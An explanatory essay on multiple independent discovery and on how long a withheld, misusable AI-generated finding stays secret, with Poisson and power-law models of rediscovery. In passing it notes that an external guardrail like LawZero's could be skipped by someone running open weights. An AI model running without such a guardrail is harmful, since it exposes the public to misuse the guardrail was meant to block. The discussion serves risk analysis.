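# Multiple independent discovery and how long a withheld AI finding stays secret

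## What it means to withhold a finding that others may make

Multiple independent discovery occurs when two or more people or groups make the same discovery without learning it from each other. The sociologist Robert Merton called such a discovery a *multiple*. Most arguments about multiples have been about credit, but multiples also affect secrecy, because someone who withholds a dangerous finding keeps it secret only until someone else finds it too. How long that takes is now a practical question, because AI systems produce scientific results, some of which could be misused, and more than one company runs such systems.

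A *withheld finding* is a result that its finder knows and deliberately does not publish because someone could misuse it. Suppose a researcher at a laboratory asks its AI system about wear in small metal parts, and one of the answers describes a cheap way to open the lock on most of the country's front doors. She tries it on her own door and it works. As far as she knows, nobody has noticed it before. If the laboratory publishes the method, locksmiths and burglars will read about it in the same week. If it keeps the result to itself, or tells only a few people, such as the manufacturer and the police, and asks them to keep quiet, the finding is withheld.

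AI companies faced decisions of this kind in late 2026. On November 30 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published theoretical research bearing on the long-term security of one family of encryption methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the company had first shown its results to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, noted that they did not say which systems the discoveries affected or what exactly the discoveries were. It is unclear whether they had Anthropic's research in mind, but the plural "companies"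 implies that at least one other company had made a disclosure. At least one result therefore seems to have been shared with a few people and not published. Outsiders have no way to count the findings that laboratories share with nobody.

### The kind of system meant

The system in the lock example is a *scientific predictor*, an AI system that answers scientific questions and proposes hypotheses but does not pursue goals or act in the world. The fullest proposal for one is the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach explicit uncertainty to their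 outputs. The system holds a probability distribution over competing theories and proposes experiments likely to tell them apart. Humans carry out the experiments, the new observations go back into the data, and the cycle repeats. Bengio and his co-authors want a system without goals because they fear that AI agents will acquire the wrong ones. They state that removing the system's goals does not by itself stop people with bad goals from misusing it, for example by asking how to build a weapon.

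LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025, is trying to build this. In September 2026 it announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents its formal safety argument and defines a predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Separate code around the predictor, called the deployment layer, can then release the answer, withhold it, or first check it against a guardrail that estimates the harm releasing it would do. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse by humans, and parts of the design exist only as requirements. LawZero's plain-language account, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), includes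 generating hypotheses in medicine and cybersecurity among the expected uses, and in those fields a true hypothesis can be hazardous. The findings of late 2026 came from the models of commercial AI companies, not from a Scientist AI, but a laboratory holding a dangerous true result has the same choice about releasing it, whatever system produced it.

### How secrecy ends

Secrecy can end through rediscovery, through leak or theft, or because outsiders work out the result from signs that someone is hiding it.

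*Rediscovery* happens when someone independently reaches a result that another has already found. The *shelf life* of a withheld finding is the time from its first discovery to its first rediscovery. If a hobbyist in another country works out the lock trick three and a half years after the laboratory did, the shelf life was three and a half years, whether or not the hobbyist tells anyone. Better security at the laboratory would not have lengthened it, because shelf life depends on how many people and machines are working on related problems and how hard the result is for them to spot.

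Theft and leaks by employees do not count as rediscovery, because the finding still comes from its first finder. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, a report on the December warning, noted that outsiders had recently shown that AI companies can be hacked, so thieves might take any code-breaking methods the companies discover. The odds of a theft have little to do with how difficult the finding was. A result that would take the rest of the world thirty years to reach can be copied onto a memory stick in an afternoon. The remedies are ordinary security measures: telling fewer people, guarding machines better, and perhaps keeping no written copy.

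Inference is harder to guard against, because precautions can themselves give the secret away. Suppose the laboratory privately tells the lock's manufacturer about the trick, and the manufacturer stops selling the model and offers free replacements without giving a reason. A curious locksmith buys an old one and takes it apart. He does not know the trick, but he knows that there is one, which helps him a good deal because he would otherwise wonder at every dead end whether there was anything to find. The drawback of the laboratory's middle option is that telling the manufacturer makes the secrecy useful by letting repairs begin, but outsiders can see those repairs.

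Something similar happened with the encryption findings. On November 28, before the agencies had spoken, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported talk of AI results too dangerous to publish in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Four days later the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, which gave anyone looking for clues a list. The list may have been a poor clue. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the guidance doesn't claim that anyone has broken those methods, and that the government hasn't approved any of them for such networks anyway. The next day, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Inferring a finding from silence produces false alarms as well as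 true ones, but even a false alarm sends people searching, and they may find something else.

The locksmith is a borderline case because he did the work himself but had a hint. A strict definition of rediscovery excludes him, since the hint came, at least indirectly, from the first finder. In real cases it is often impossible to tell whether a later finder had a hint, because he may not remember the rumours he heard or may have reasons not to mention them.

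If "secret" means that nobody outside the circle chosen by the first finder knows the result, then secrecy lasts until the earliest of the three events. Shelf life is therefore the longest that secrecy can last. A laboratory with perfect security and discretion would keep the finding secret for that whole time, and a real laboratory will sometimes keep it secret for less. The rest of the subject concerns only this upper limit, because a laboratory cannot extend it by being careful, and if it is short, even a careful laboratory will keep the finding secret only briefly.

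### Who finds it next, and what they do

The next to find the lock trick might be another human laboratory, a rival company's model or a member of the public with an AI system at home. They would differ in how quickly they found it and in what could keep the finding from becoming public.

A metallurgist at a university would probably reach the same finding slowly, through her own work on wear. Her colleagues, funder or journal editor might ask whether the result should be published, but her career depends on publishing. She may also not notice the danger, because she is thinking about metal rather than doors, and could mention the trick in an appendix.

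The route to rediscovery is shorter with a rival company's model, because someone can ask a similar system a similar question. The rival may have a guardrail that blocks the answer, or an employee responsible for reporting such findings to the government. Several companies evidently reported discoveries before the December announcement, but the agencies did not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether two companies had found the same thing. Knowing that would help more than almost any other fact about the episode in estimating how long a withheld finding stays secret.

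The member of the public uses an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and the protections may be absent. In LawZero's design the guardrail sits in code outside the predictor, so a person who had the predictor's parameters could run it without the guardrail, and no company would see the question. How soon this finder appears depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading ones. In *AI #197* (December 2026), the commentator thezvi wrote that some of what AI cracks next could have terrifying consequences, more so if the closed models of American firms had no large lead in capability. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) describes a joint statement in which the US agencies expect these capabilities to come into widespread use, including by criminals and hostile states.

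What the second finder does matters as much as who they are. If the metallurgist publishes, the secret ends for everyone on a known date. Burglars learn the trick, but householders learn of it too, and the first laboratory can at least say that its silence kept the trick out of print until then.

If the second finder also stays silent, the finding's shelf life has ended, but the first laboratory does not know it. It cannot tell whether it alone has the finding or six other laboratories are also withholding it. This may cause no harm for years, but each additional holder is another place from which the result can leak, and the first laboratory will go on planning as if it were the only one.

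The worst case is a second finder who uses the result and tells nobody. If the finding is a way to open locks, for example, break-ins rise, police can't explain them because the doors show no damage, and owners go on trusting their locks. The laboratory that withheld the finding could have warned them, so its silence contributes to the harm. The second finder has good reason to stay hidden, since publication would prompt people to change their locks. Secretly breaking encryption could be worse, because it would also expose messages collected earlier. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read once they are able to, and an adversary who became able to would gain nothing by announcing it.

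### "Someone will find it anyway"

People who hear the lock example tend to have one of two reactions. Some say that someone will find the trick anyway, because it is a property of the lock, the lock is on millions of doors, and the tools for noticing such things get cheaper every year. On this view, withholding the finding keeps honest people ignorant and delays dishonest people only a little, so the laboratory might as well publish it so that repairs can begin.

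Others say that every year of delay helps, even if a trick for opening a lock is bound to come out. Until burglars learn it, there are fewer burglaries, and the manufacturer can redesign the lock and householders can replace the old one.

The two reactions, that others will find it anyway and that withholding it gains years, are both reasonable and conflict less than they seem to. "Anyway" leaves out when rediscovery will happen. If it is certain but thirty years off, the first reaction is true but gives almost no reason to publish now. If it is three weeks off, the second is still true in a sense, but the gain is only weeks. The second also assumes that somebody uses the time, and nobody is redesigning the lock if the finding stays in a drawer. The agencies' December statement includes both ideas, that the capabilities will spread and that industry should upgrade its systems before they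 do.

The guardrail in LawZero's design shows how much the decision to withhold can depend on that date. As Bengio and colleagues define it, the guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it abstains. It blocks the answer when the gap in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) exceeds a set threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing the lock trick gives a 20% chance of a national wave of burglaries within five years. If nobody else is likely to find the trick in that time, the chance if the system withholds it might be 1%, a gap of about 3.2. If a rival's model will probably find it within months, that chance might be 15%, and the gap shrinks to about 0.35. With the threshold at 1, the system withholds the answer in the first case and releases it in the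 second, although the risk from publishing is the same and only the estimate of when others will find the trick has changed.

Anyone who sets the threshold for withholding a finding, or estimates how soon others will make it, ought to worry that self-interest can distort the estimate. Bengio has acknowledged that even a safe method could do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and Fortune (2026) reported that this is why LawZero is pairing its research with a heavyweight board. But a board can persuade itself that rivals are a month behind if it wants credit for a discovery, or ten years behind if it wants a private advantage. The belief that a finding will come out anyway can also be self-fulfilling. If five laboratories hold the same result and each publishes because it expects another to do so, the result comes out at once, though all five might have preferred to keep it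 secret.

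## What sociologists learned from simultaneous discoveries

For more than a century, some anthropologists and sociologists have argued that if one person hadn't made a discovery, someone else would have. The early defenders of this claim used it to argue about genius and heredity, and their argument had little to do with secrecy. In *The Superorganic* (1917), the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber set out to refute the idea that a people's achievements come from its inborn ability. He granted that inventors are unusually able, but he thought able people appear at about the same rate in every large population and period, so their ability can't explain why one century got the calculus and another didn't. He concluded that what an inventor invents has to come from the civilisation around him.

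Kroeber's best evidence was how often two people have the same idea at nearly the same time. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Charles Darwin had hesitated over natural selection for twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace's shorter statement of the same idea prompted him to publish. Kroeber asked readers to suppose that Wallace had died at sea and that Darwin had then fallen fatally ill with his theory unpublished. He thought others were close behind and would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time".

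Kroeber was bolder about Gregor Mendel, whose experiments on heredity in plants made little impression from the 1860s until 1900, when three botanists announced the same principles within a few weeks of each other. Kroeber wrote that without those three, six others would have announced the principles within another year. His only evidence for that speed was the three botanists. His one reservation was that a discovery needs the right kind of talent, so Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would probably not have worked out the calculus.

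### The list of 148

Five years later, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas supported the thesis with a list of 148 multiples, including inventions as well as discoveries. Physics and electricity account for 49 of them, mathematics for 27, chemistry for 21, astronomy and physiology for 16 each, mechanical inventions for 13, and biology and psychology for the remaining six. In some entries, the discoveries were very close in time. Four observers reported sunspots in 1611, and in 1838 three astronomers each made what counts as the first measurement of a star's parallax, the small yearly shift that gives its distance. Other entries are more disputed, such as the telescope, which has nine claimants.

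Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, says Ogburn and Thomas combed through scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks, but their note to the list mentions only histories of the various sciences. The difference matters because a history of chemistry is mostly about people who found something, whereas notebooks would also have turned up people who got only partway to a discovery. Ogburn and Thomas also acknowledged in the note that one finder's version was often more complete than another's, and that rival claimants sometimes disputed each other's independence. They marked doubtful names and dates with a question mark and left out a few cases, among them the circulation of the blood, because the two candidates had contributed such different amounts.

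Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor turns out to be. Kelly quotes their example: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The preconditions are the parts and a reason to put them together, and Ogburn thought the parts mattered more. People wanted faster transport and fewer infant deaths long before they had the engine or the medicine to achieve them. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, describes a similar case from the seventeenth century. Sailors badly needed a way to find their longitude, and the moon's motion offered one, but nobody could work out that motion properly until Newton's mechanics existed. Even then, the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited the result.

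If this is right, how long a withheld finding stays secret depends on whether the ideas behind it are public and whether anyone has a reason to combine them. It has little to do with how clever the first finder was. The reason can be harmless, as the metallurgist's interest in wear shows.

Ogburn thought the argument fit some inventions better than others. The steamboat looked inevitable to him, given boats and steam engines, but the wheel did not, because people very probably invented it in only one place, although other places also had rolling logs and draught animals. He supposed that some further condition must have been missing in those other places, and that "chance" is the name people give to conditions they can't describe.

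### Discoveries that publication cut short

Forty years later, Merton (1963) complained in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that people had been noticing multiple discoveries for at least a century and a half but had kept announcing the same hypothesis without developing it. He lists Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among those who had come upon it.

Merton began his own development of the idea with *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), which rests on a detailed examination of 264 multiples, or discoveries made independently more than once. He first argued that multiples are far too common to treat as curiosities. He then proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like *singletons*, or discoveries made only once. On this view, singletons need a special explanation, whereas most people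 assume that a discovery normally has one discoverer and that coincidences need explaining.

Merton proposed that many singletons, discoveries credited to one person, are forestalled multiples. Several people are working towards a result, one of them publishes, and the rest drop the problem or never submit their papers. The record then shows one name, although three or four people would have reached the result. Ogburn anticipated part of this argument in 1922, when he remarked that a list of inventions made only once would prove little, because nobody needs to reinvent what everyone already knows about.

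The evidence on how often this happens is indirect, because people who give up on a problem seldom write a paper about it. Merton pointed to an American clearing house for biological research, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, which existed partly to spare scientists the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that someone else had done the work. He found that followers of the French reformer Saint-Simon made much the same complaint in 1828. He also cited a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as their most common motive after curiosity. This evidence shows that researchers expect others to be close behind them, but not how often they are right.

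Merton's argument about forestalling is the part of his work that bears most directly on withheld findings, because nobody abandons their own research over a result they haven't heard about. Suppose the laboratory with the lock trick publishes. The metallurgist reads about it, sees that part of her work on wear is no longer new, and turns to something else. The trick is recorded as a singleton, a discovery with one finder. If the laboratory keeps quiet, she and the others who were on the way to the trick carry on, and it becomes a multiple. So the proportion of published discoveries with more than one finder should understate, perhaps badly, how often someone would repeat a result that its finder kept secret.

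Publication stops people from repeating a result, but it also draws newcomers into the field, which secrecy doesn't do. A field whose most exciting result is secret may look dull to students, who will then go elsewhere. In the first few years, the effect on repetition probably matters more, because the people already working in the field need nothing from the first finder. After twenty years, it is harder to say which effect matters more.

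Merton described a genius as someone whose discoveries, had they remained unknown, others would eventually have made, though it would have taken many lesser scientists to make them all. This suggests that if someone withholds a whole body of work by an exceptional researcher, different people will rediscover parts of it in different years. The first part they rediscover may or may not be harmless.

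Merton also noted that a second discovery confirms the first, though he allowed that people have sometimes made the same mistake independently. A laboratory that tells nobody about its result loses one of the ordinary ways of learning that the result is wrong.

Merton's thesis is very hard to refute. If two people make a discovery independently, it counts as a multiple, and if only one does, the explanation is that publication stopped others from reaching it. Merton knew this, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes a passage in which he called his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". Testing it requires results that the first finder kept secret, so that publication could not have stopped anyone else from finding them.

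### Results left in a drawer

The English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, who died in 1810, published some of his work and kept the rest among his papers. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of his discoveries were still unknown after his death and that other people made them again. The sociologist Robert Merton used Cavendish as evidence that discoveries don't depend on a particular mind.

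Two of Henry Cavendish's electrical results can be dated well enough to show how long it took someone else to publish them. In the early 1770s he established by experiment that the force between electric charges falls off with the square of the distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, about a dozen years later. In January 1781 Cavendish found that the current through a conductor rises in proportion to the voltage, now known as Ohm's law. Georg Ohm published it in 1827, 46 years later. Nobody saw Cavendish's version of either law until James Clerk Maxwell edited his electrical papers in 1879. As far as anyone knows, Cavendish wasn't trying to prevent misuse, but his results stayed about as secret as they would have if he had been.

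Darwin and Newton provide two more cases. Kroeber dated Darwin's idea of natural selection to 1838, and Wallace's paper on the same idea came twenty years later, in 1858. Darwin waited to publish because he expected hostility. Ogburn and Thomas dated Newton's calculus to 1671 and Leibniz's to 1676, five years apart.

The four gaps of five, twelve, twenty and 46 years should not be averaged. They concern some of the most famous results in science, and people remember the unpublished first versions largely because a second finder made the subject famous. A result that nobody repeated and whose only record was destroyed can't appear on any list. Cavendish is better evidence than Darwin or Newton because his papers survived, so a reader could check which of his results others had repeated by 1879. Merton needed only the repeated results for his argument, but estimating how long a withheld finding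 stays secret also requires the unrepeated ones.

The intervals may also be too long, because each ends with a second finder who published. Someone in Lyon, for example, may have measured the force between charges in 1778, seven years before Coulomb, and never published the result. The interval should then end in 1778, but historians would have no record of it.

### Whether two people found the same thing

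Critics of the lists of simultaneous discoveries have usually been arguing about credit or about whether history follows laws. Some of their objections are weaker when applied to how long a finding stays secret, and one or two are stronger.

One objection to lists of multiples is that they contain only people who succeeded. Merton conceded that historians ordinarily have no idea how many others were working on a problem without solving it. Fitting a statistical distribution to the lists gives an estimate of how many discoveries made by only one person they leave out, but not of how many people tried and failed. Merton's partial reply was that a result with several finders at least shows that the problem was within reach of more than one person. That is true, but a withheld finding might be within reach of only one, and the lists give no way to recognise such a finding in advance.

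People credited with the same discovery may not have found the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas credited the conservation of energy to five people, with dates of 1843 and 1847. The historian Thomas Kuhn denied that this was a simultaneous discovery. In the passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn instead describes a rapid and untidy appearance of the experimental and conceptual elements from which others soon put the theory together. On this view, the five men had different fragments, and later readers made them into a single discovery.

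Whitty, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, thinks mathematics allows finer judgements because one can compare two theorems line by line. Even there, the match is often loose. In 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto proved a basic result about which problems are hard for computers, and Leonid Levin in Moscow simultaneously reached a result that Whitty calls roughly equivalent. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about flows through networks in 1954, and Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version of it in Bratislava in 1956. That same year Claude Shannon and his colleagues remarked that communications engineers seemed to have long taken the theorem for granted without a proof. Similarly, a trick may be new to laboratories and journals but common knowledge among locksmiths, who have never had a reason to write it down.

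The objection that two discoveries were not really the same mostly doesn't matter to someone trying to keep a secret, because the concern is whether the second result allows the same misuse. If a metallurgist withholds a theory of how locks wear, a burglar with a cruder version may still be able to open the door. Rediscoveries that allow the misuse are therefore more common than exact rediscoveries. But if the harm depends on having the whole theory, five people with one fragment each may be harmless for years, until someone puts the fragments together.

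### Whether they found it separately

Many well-known pairs of simultaneous discoverers turn out to have been in touch. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson both proved a theorem in algebra now named only after Wedderburn, and Whitty notes that they were working at the same institution at the time. Whitty also thinks it quite conceivable that Augustin-Louis Cauchy knew that Évariste Galois had discovered Cauchy's theorem slightly before him.

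The rediscovery of Mendel's law, the famous case Kroeber was surest of, may be the weakest. Müller-Wille (2018) deliberately writes that the three botanists of 1900 "claimed" to have rediscovered the law independently. Mendel's paper had gone unnoticed "with some exceptions", but it had been in print since 1866, so a botanist could have read it. If any of the three learned the law from the paper, he did not rediscover it. Other historians argue that the three had their own priority to worry about, and that they and their successors read into Mendel's pea experiments a relevance that nobody had seen before.

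Other cases are hard to explain away. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that arises when adding powers of whole numbers, appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty reports that two scholars examined the possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures and concluded that this was probably a coincidence. They found it all the more striking because the numbers are so specific that no general trend in mathematics made their discovery inevitable.

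Many simultaneous discoveries fall between copying and coincidence, because people worked separately but from the same published starting point, which Whitty calls an "unlocking idea". In 1859 Bernhard Riemann outlined a plan for tackling the distribution of prime numbers, and in 1896 two mathematicians independently carried it through. In 2005 three others ended a stalemate of nearly twenty years over small gaps between primes, and in 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard separately built on their work. A long classification published in 1987 led to at least three independent proofs of another result around 2003. In each case the solutions arrived close together, between eight and 37 years after the unlocking idea.

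Those pairs still count as independent. They also suggest that anyone keeping a result secret can check whether the idea that made it possible is already published. If it is, others can start from the same place. If the finder kept that idea private too, others may be much further from the result than the time elapsed suggests.

Whitty adds that simultaneous discovery should be less likely when a result depends on heavy machinery, by which he means very long, specialised proofs that few people can use. His example is a theorem about colouring graphs that Tom Fowler proved in his 1998 doctoral dissertation, using methods that a small, well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it that year. By the same reasoning, a hazardous result that only a few specialists have the tools to reach should stay secret longer than one that any competent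 graduate could reach. However, those specialists probably know one another, and a result spreads faster through gossip than through rediscovery.

### Gaps of decades, and how soon

A last objection is that discoveries a century apart aren't simultaneous. Ogburn and Thomas credit one theorem in geometry to Pascal in 1639, MacLaurin around 1720 and Bessel in 1820, and a principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries apart. Such entries are weak evidence that discoveries happen when existing knowledge makes them possible, and Ogburn and Thomas said that most of the widely separated cases had special explanations.

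Discoveries made decades apart are more useful than near-simultaneous ones for estimating how long a finding might stay secret. Whitty gives several examples. Kepler classified a family of tilings of the plane in 1619, and others did so again in 1887, 1905 and 1907, the last of them an Italian entomologist. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, but most of it turned out to be in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggested that nobody had pursued it in between because it wasn't yet of much use. If he is right, a result can be neglected for a century until demand for it grows, and then two people can find it in the same year.

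These results were in print all along, but people overlooked them. They are a poor guide to how long a withheld finding stays secret, because anyone could have found them in the right book without rediscovering them. They do show that how long a result goes unnoticed may have little to do with its difficulty.

The dates in the lists need care. Kroeber dates Leibniz's calculus to 1684 and Newton's to 1687, which reverses the order in the 1922 list and makes the gap three years instead of five. The 1922 list dates both Darwin's and Wallace's discovery of natural selection to 1858, which would imply that the idea was never kept secret, although Darwin had held it back for two decades. Lists based on publication dates record when secrecy ended, but usually not when it began.

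Sociologists have good evidence that rediscovery is common and does not depend on a particular genius. Those who proposed this thesis claimed less about how quickly rediscovery happens than people who repeat it now. Ogburn asked why the aeroplane hadn't been invented ten years earlier. He answered that it needed a light and powerful engine, among many other things, and admitted that nobody could describe the conditions fully enough to determine the date. He did think that inventions multiply as the stock of earlier ones grows, somewhat like money at compound interest. If so, the 46 years between Cavendish and Ohm probably overestimate how long rediscovery would take now, by an unknown amount.

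Merton came closest to addressing time directly when he discussed research grants. He warned officials who wanted to avoid paying two teams to solve the same problem that discoveries are "inevitable" only under conditions that remain poorly understood. Nobody knew how many scientists, of what competence, must work on a given kind of problem to make a solution likely within a given number of years. With too few, the discovery might be far from inevitable, at least for a while. A laboratory withholding a finding doesn't know this number either, and it is harder for the laboratory to find out, because asking who else is working on the problem can easily interest others in it.

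## How many discoveries have more than one finder

Merton could not say how many scientists it takes to make a discovery likely. A narrower question is easier to put into numbers: of all the discoveries that people make, how many have more than one finder? In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price treated this as a matter of chance, and from 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea. Suppose that many people are in a position to make a particular discovery, that each has a small chance of making it, and that nobody's success changes anyone else's chance. The number of finders then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If μ (the Greek letter mu) is the expected number of finders, the probability of exactly k finders is

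P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. If 500 laboratories each have a 0.2% chance of noticing the lock trick, for example, μ is 1.

At μ = 1, the Poisson model gives a 37% chance that nobody makes a discovery, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. People therefore make 63% of the possible discoveries, and about 42% of those (26 out of 63) are multiples. So a long list of multiples, which Kroeber and Ogburn took as a sign that discoveries are inevitable, can occur even when more than a third of possible discoveries never happen.

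### The odds for someone who has found something

About 42% of discoveries have more than one finder, but a person who has just made a discovery is more likely than that to share it. Among 1,000 possible discoveries, each with μ = 1, about 368 have a single finder, 184 have two, 61 have three and 19 have four or more. Of the 1,000 finders in total, 368 are alone and 632, or 63%, share their discovery. The share is higher for finders because a discovery with three finders counts once among discoveries but three times among finders.

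The formula gives the same answer directly. Her finding the trick doesn't change the other searchers' chances of finding it, so the number of other finders is still Poisson with mean 1. The chance that there are none is e^(−1), or 37%, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

Some of those other finders made the discovery before her. If a laboratory could be sure that it was the first finder, the average chance of a second would be 42%, since every discovery has exactly one first finder and 42% of discoveries have a second. But a laboratory can seldom be sure, because an earlier finder may also have kept quiet. And even a first finder faces a chance close to 63% if it makes the discovery very early, with nearly all the searching still to come.

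### Testing the model against the lists

The model can be tested only on multiples, because nobody can observe the 37% of potential discoveries that it predicts will have no finder, and the historical lists leave out those with only one. Under the Poisson formula, discoveries with three finders should be μ/3 times as common as those with two, those with four μ/4 times as common as those with three, and so on, so large multiples should be very rare. At μ = 1, the chance of nine or more finders is about one in 900,000. Ogburn and Thomas's short list nevertheless contains such a case, the telescope, though some of its claimants may have heard of each other's work.

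Simonton's collection of 1,434 multiples is by far the largest assembled by hand. In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different explanation for such counts, in which communication between scientists plays a part. Simonton's reply, *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986), analyzed their model. If news of a discovery makes other people drop the problem, as Merton thought, the published record should contain fewer large multiples than the Poisson formula predicts.

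The data seem to depart from the formula in the other direction. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared four collections with a Poisson curve: the 264 multiples that Merton examined, Simonton's 1,434, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified from citations. In all four, discoveries with many finders are far more common than the Poisson formula predicts. The collections instead fit a power law, in which the number of discoveries falls more slowly as the number of finders rises. Li, Lin and Wu still agree with Merton's main point, concluding that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

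The protein collection is better evidence than Merton's or Simonton's because it covers one field over 18 years and uses measured similarity between proteins. Merton's collection runs from 1600 to 1950 and Simonton's from 1350 to 1990, so each mixes periods when a handful of people did science with periods when many thousands did. Lists of this kind also favour famous cases, and a discovery with six claimants is more likely to have become famous because of the dispute between them.

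### Counting multiples from citations

The 624 citation cases rest on a measure called the disruption index, or D-index, which is meant to show whether a paper replaced the work it built on. For any given paper, let Ni be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nj the number that cite both it and its references, and Nk the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

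D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

If 100 later papers cite a new article, 80 of them without citing anything in its bibliography, and another 300 cite works in the bibliography but not the article, D is (80 − 20) / 400, or 0.15. A value near 1 means that people cite the new work and have stopped citing the older ones. Most papers score close to zero because their references include a far more famous work.

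Li and colleagues argue that D mainly measures whether a paper has displaced its single most-cited reference. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, looked for papers that had displaced the same reference, and treated those as multiples. For example, Alan Turing's 1937 paper on what machines can compute and Alonzo Church's 1936 paper both reworked a result that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931. Two 1953 papers, one by James Watson and Francis Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, replaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken triple helix of DNA with the double helix.

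The inference that papers made the same discovery because they displaced the same paper is weak, since two papers can make a predecessor obsolete in unrelated ways. Li and colleagues support it by showing that a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference share a subject label 62% of the time, against 1.5% for papers paired at random. But papers nearly always cite work in their own subject, so a higher match rate than random pairs is expected, and a label as broad as "molecular biology" covers thousands of different findings.

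The measure also doesn't establish that discoveries were independent. Li and colleagues describe Franklin and Gosling's double helix as an independent proposal, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results before they published. For questions of secrecy, this case is closer to a leak than to a rediscovery.

The index also tends to miss multiples whose finders cite each other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) gives an extreme case. Two papers report the same breakthrough, and every later paper cites both and nothing older, so each scores 1, the maximum. If one of the two also cites the other, the cited paper becomes one of its references. Every later paper then moves from Ni to Nj, and the citing paper's score falls from 1 to −1. Kim and colleagues built a different measure, which places each paper in a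 mathematical space according to the whole network of citations around it, and examined the ten papers on which the two measures disagreed most. All ten involved either simultaneous discoveries or one breakthrough that its authors had split between two papers.

These faults weaken the 624 cases a good deal. They leave the long tail standing, since the other three collections don't use the index.

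### When some things are easier to find than others

The most likely reason for a long tail is that μ varies between discoveries. Thousands of people may be close to one result while nobody is close to another, so a single average describes neither.

This matters more to a finder than to a historian, because finders are concentrated on the easy discoveries. A discovery with μ = 4 has, on average, four times as many finders as one with μ = 1. To get the number of other finders that a typical finder should expect, each discovery therefore has to count in proportion to its μ, and the answer is the average of μ² divided by the average of μ. Statisticians often describe unequal quantities of this sort with a gamma distribution, a curve with a mean m and a shape r, where a small r means great inequality. Its variance is m²/r, so the average of μ² is m² + m²/r. Dividing by m gives

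expected other finders = m(1 + 1/r)

If every discovery had the same μ, r would be infinite and the formula would give m, as in the simple model. The more μ varies between discoveries, the more other finders each finder should expect, even if the average number of finders per discovery stays the same. The table keeps that average at one.

| Spread of μ (mean 1) | Possible discoveries never made | Multiples among discoveries made | Finder's chance of at least one other | Expected other finders |
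|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple Poisson) | 37% | 42% | 63% | 1 |
| r = 1 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 2 |
| r = 0.25 | 67% | 60% | 87% | 5 |

In the bottom row, two-thirds of the possible discoveries are never made, yet someone who makes one can be fairly confident that someone else has made it too. Both happen because searchers concentrate on a few possible discoveries and leave the rest alone.

An average of five other finders can mislead, though. Suppose that of 1,000 possible discoveries, 100 are easy, with μ = 5.5, and 900 are hard, with μ = 0.5. The mean μ is still 1, and a finder has 3.25 others on average, but that average describes neither kind of discovery. The chance that someone else also finds a discovery is 99.6% for an easy one and 39% for a hard one. If the lock trick is easy, withholding it can only delay disclosure. If it is hard, the laboratory will more likely than not remain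 the only finder.

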